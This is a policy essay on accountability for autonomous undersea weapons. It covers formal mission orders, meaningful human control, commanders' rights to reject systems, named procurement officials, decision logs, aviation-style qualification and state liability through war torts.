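*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) describes a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School to write mission orders in a structured language that officers and machines can both read. An order is a set of goals, such as search, patrol or attack. Each goal has an area and instructions for what to do next if it succeeds or fails. Software turns the order into logical statements and checks them for contradictions, including conflicts with legal constraints. The officer also has to understand the order, and Brutzman's test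 is whether the officer could hand the same order to a human team. An order that fails this test probably needs rewriting.

In one of the project's test cases, an enemy uses decoy signals to make a friendly hospital ship look like a threat. Drones attack the ship if they simply sense, decide and act. They hold their fire and report the signals if their orders require them to identify the source and get human permission. As of September 2020 the project was still building and testing these missions, so they illustrate the design more than they show that it works.

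Suppose the admiral responds to the captain's worries about the patrol by requiring a human to confirm every target, while keeping the vessels under radio silence. Each instruction sounds reasonable, but together they prevent the vessels from ever firing. A checker could expose this contradiction before launch, and the captain could take the result to the admiral, who would still have to decide how to resolve it. Brutzman allows supervisors to give authorisation in advance, so the admiral could remove the contradiction by approving all attacks beforehand, which would return the patrol to its original terms.

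An order can also be free of contradictions and still be bad. The type of logic the project uses cannot express two of its rules, that a vehicle must be able to identify every constraint on its mission and that it must be capable of every goal. These rules would have protected the fishing boat. "Do not fire on fishing boats" is consistent even if the software has never seen a wooden trawler. Another program, or a person with a checklist, could compare the order with a record of what each vessel can recognise. But a checklist allows only yes or no, and a vessel's ability to recognise something is better described as a success rate, such as 999 times in 1,000 under test conditions.

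### Meaningful human control on Miller's terms

Campaigners and many governments want a treaty to require meaningful human control, but they have not agreed on what the term means. To some, it implies direct human control of everything the weapon does. According to Miller, American delegates to the UN talks have objected that the term "obscures rather than clarifies" the real difficulties, and have argued that the aim should be for machines to carry out commanders' intentions.

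Miller proposes to define the term by what command responsibility already demands. Commanders do not control each pull of a trigger. They train their forces, set limits and look into possible crimes. A weapon would therefore be under meaningful human control if its design let the commander:

- understand its capabilities and limitations, and explain them to the force
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates
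- investigate why it did something unexpected.

These are minimum requirements. Where there are many civilians, the commander may also need no-fire areas or live supervision. If a mission is lawful only with supervision, the weapon must stop attacking when it loses its link.

The chosen patrol might pass all three tests even if no human ever sees a target, provided that the engineers tested the software on local boats and the vessels keep good records. If the error rate is too high for unsupervised use in this strait, the third test would rule out the silence. On the imposed patrol, the captain cannot set the limits, but the admiral can. Miller stresses that command responsibility applies at every level, so the duty falls on the admiral, who has the power to set them.

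A standard of control does not guarantee that anyone is guilty when something goes wrong. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that a well-tested weapon could cause a serious violation even when its operator is well informed and well trained. Investigators would know who had been in control, but that person would have done nothing criminal. Miller accepts this but denies that it is a loophole, because the same is true when a guided bomb goes astray. He adds that a failure can be unforeseeable only the first time. After that, the commander must investigate, and may be criminally liable for carrying on as before.

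That reply works poorly on a silent patrol. The captain learns of all the wrong shots at the same time, so the first cannot serve as a warning about the second. Software that has failed on trawlers may later fail on ferries for a different reason. Miller's reply depends on short missions and prompt reports, but his three tests require neither.

No treaty is about to settle the definition. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN's conventional weapons convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

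### A right to reject the vessels

If a navy cannot or will not give the captain more control, it can change what the captain answers for. Devitt draws a comparison with medicine, where a care directive loses its validity if the patient signed it on misleading or insufficient information. Devitt argues that a commander is likewise not morally responsible for what the machine does if the commander acted under coercion or received partial information to suit somebody's agenda. This comparison supports letting commanders say no, because a captain's signature means little if the captain could not have withheld it.

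The American rules described earlier let an officer decline a command, but give a captain no formal power to reject a particular system. A workable rule might give the captain the test record and two weeks of trials in local waters. The captain could then accept the vessels, accept them with restrictions such as five-day patrols, or reject them with reasons. The admiral could overrule the captain, but only in writing, and would then answer for the risks the captain had named.

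If the captain had warned about wooden trawlers in the letter and a vessel on the imposed patrol fired on one, the admiral would then have to explain the decision to impose the patrol. The letter would also be evidence for a later inquiry. The captain would still answer for a skipped inspection or a mistyped boundary.

Captains might object to everything, since they would lose little by it and would shift the blame upwards. Admirals would soon overrule objections without reading them. A navy could discourage blanket objections by accepting only those specific enough to test, and by counting groundless ones against the captain. The procedure need not delay urgent operations much, because an admiral can overrule a captain in a few minutes. The admiral also has the final say, so officers cannot veto their government's choice of weapons.

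The right would also bring a duty. Under Miller's reading of the law, a commander may not rely unreasonably on superiors' claims about a weapon. If superiors overstated its reliability, the service may discipline them for failing to train the commander properly, but a captain who should have known better can be liable too. A captain who had two weeks of trials would have fewer excuses for not knowing.

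### Named officials for design, testing and approval

The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has suggested "procurement responsibility", under which the military or civilian officials who acquire a weapon answer for foreseeable failures in its review. A navy could extend this by naming the person responsible for each major decision: choosing the training images, judging the tests sufficient, accepting the error rate and approving the weapon for particular waters. Devitt's directive similarly divides responsibility between manufacturer and commander. She compares it with legislation Australia was considering for self-driving cars, which would make the software company liable while the car drives itself and the human liable after taking over.

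An investigator could then ask the testing official why the 3,000 test images included no local boats. The captain would answer for how the vessels were used within the limits of their approval, but would no longer be the only officer whose career was at risk.

Crootof opposes Corn's version because it amounts to a crime of negligence. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would be a war criminal if negligence were a war crime. Prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. A court would also struggle to explain why carelessness with an autonomous weapon is criminal when the same carelessness with another weapon is not. Her argument against imprisoning careless officials is persuasive, but it does not apply to removing them from their posts, as the Navy already does with captains.

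People who share a decision can also blame one another. Crootof thinks courts could decide who is responsible, since they routinely settle such questions, and it would be easier if the navy had named the responsible people before the accident. A navy may be able to hold only its own officials accountable. Human Rights Watch (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles to holding companies accountable.

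### Logs of what the machine and the people did

This division of blame works only if someone can reconstruct why a weapon fired. In 2021 Miller considered it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out afterwards why an AI system had acted as it did. He therefore called for "understandable AI", which lets people review the basis for a machine's actions. Without it, he expected commanders either to restrict autonomous weapons severely or to conclude that they could not use them lawfully. Brutzman's mission language helps with part of this by storing a vehicle's recorded movements in the same format as its orders, so officers can replay a mission and compare the two.

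People's decisions need a record as well. Australia's official account of its weapons controls, which Devitt summarises, requires an auditable trail of decisions at every stage from design to the order to attack. On the patrol, the vessel's log might show that it followed its settings, with a score of 0.985 on two sensors for 22 seconds. The record of people's decisions would show who set the limit at 0.98 and whether anyone warned that this was too low.

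An accurate log can still mislead. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence. The figure measures how well the object fits the software's training, and the "truck" may be a cardboard cut-out made to fool the software. Likewise, a score of 0.985 is a measure of the vessel's confidence and doesn't explain its error. If the vessel saved its images, engineers could run altered copies through the same software, removing a mast or changing the light, until they found the cause. This would work only if the vessel returned, because its log would be lost if it sank, and sending copies to the other vessels would break the silence.

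### Governance copied from military aviation

Senior officers already accept personal liability for events in which they took no direct part. In a 2019 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Mark McCallum attributes this to their trust in governance systems. Those systems check that procedures match higher instructions, that people and equipment follow the procedures, and that the results are what the service wanted. In McCallum's view, these systems also make mission command possible, because they give commanders grounds for trusting subordinates.

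McCallum suggests copying the system used for military aircraft. Engineers oversee aircraft design, construction and maintenance, while a separate operational system recruits, trains and retests the crews. An autonomous machine belongs partly to each, since it is equipment that has been trained. He therefore wants new authorities to design and approve the data used to train and test these machines. Machines might also hold qualifications, as aircrew do, and take regular tests to keep them.

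A qualification for open ocean would give the captain of the 12 vessels much the same information as the approval papers that American policy already requires, but it would lapse unless the vessels kept passing their tests.

Retesting a machine is harder than retesting a pilot. Examiners can learn a lot about a pilot from a few hours in the air because they know roughly how human skill carries over from one task to another. Software may need thousands of trials, although a computer can work through that many recorded images overnight. McCallum himself raises a more serious problem: some machines keep learning in service, so the software in use may no longer be the version that qualified. A navy could stop its vessels learning at sea, but they would then be slower to adapt when the enemy changed its disguises.

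### State liability without fault

Crootof is mainly concerned with cases in which an autonomous weapon commits a serious violation although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks nobody should go to prison in such cases, but that somebody should pay compensation. Domestic law separates crimes from *torts*, which are wrongs that lead to compensation. She proposes a matching category of "war torts", for which the state would be responsible. The same act could be both a war crime and a war tort.

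Liability would be strict, so a state would pay for harm caused by its autonomous weapons even if everyone had been careful. A victim's family could hardly prove which engineer or officer had been careless, while the state has the money and controls how the weapons are built and used. Strict liability also gives the state a reason to consider both how often and how carefully it uses such weapons.

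If the navy had to pay a hypothetical $2 million for every wrong shot, it would expect to pay $4 million for a patrol in the busy strait and $400,000 for one in the quieter waters. Moving the patrol would save money if the move cost less than $3.6 million. If the navy had to pay only for carelessness, and its tests and settings were reasonable, it would expect to pay nothing in either place, so it would have no financial reason to move.

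The *Vincennes* case suggests that states object less to paying compensation than to being blamed. The United States offered compensation soon after its cruiser shot down the Iranian airliner, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, which contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account. Under strict liability, the families would not have to wait for this disagreement to be resolved before being compensated.

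The 2016 proposal covers only serious violations of the law of war. An honest mistake after careful preparation may break no law, and the fishing crew's families might then get no compensation. In a later article also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes making states pay for harm to civilians from lawful as well as unlawful acts, which would clearly cover the fishing boat.

If navies had to pay for civilian deaths, a rich one might pay and continue as before. Crootof acknowledges that tort law regulates dangerous activities while criminal law forbids them. She would keep both, so a reckless launch would still be a crime.

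States' reasons for agreeing to such liability are less obvious. Crootof admits that decades of campaigning for similar liability for environmental damage have achieved little. She replies that states can avoid liability altogether for environmental damage, whereas after a massacre by an autonomous weapon the public would demand a culprit and courts would stretch criminal law to find one. She concludes that states should prefer to pay. The failure in Geneva in November gives little sign that they agree, although a single state could begin with its own legislation. The usual substitute is a special body for one conflict, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, objects that such bodies have limited jurisdiction and tend to serve politically popular victims.

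War torts would do little to change the captain's control, and a navy could still relieve the captain of command. But the families' compensation would no longer depend on proving the captain guilty, and the captain could explain what happened without putting that compensation at risk.

### Who should answer for which failure

One accident can involve several failures. If nobody tested the software on local trawlers and the admiral then chose the busiest part of the strait, the testing official and the admiral should each answer in full for their own decision, regardless of the other's fault.

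In the table, "law now" includes American service discipline as well as criminal law. A state is already responsible for its violations of the law of war, separately from any individual's responsibility. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines state responsibility for developing autonomous weapons as well as for using them.

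| Failure | Example from the patrol | Who should answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor design | The software has no category for surrender | A named design official, with the manufacturer answering to the navy | Proposal |
| Inadequate testing | Nobody tested the software on local trawlers | The named officials who judged the tests sufficient and approved the vessels | Proposal, though the duty to test is already American policy |
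| Bad deployment choice | The vessels go to the busy strait when quieter waters would do | Whoever chose the area, the dates and the silence | Law now, though the navy can also relieve a captain who chose none of them |
| Ignored warning | The same software sails again after a wrong shot | Whoever had the warning and the power to act on it | Law now; clearing a captain whose objection the admiral overruled is a proposal |
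| Unforeseeable behaviour | Two vessels react to each other and sink a ferry | The state, by paying compensation; the captain gives an account but takes no blame | Proposal |
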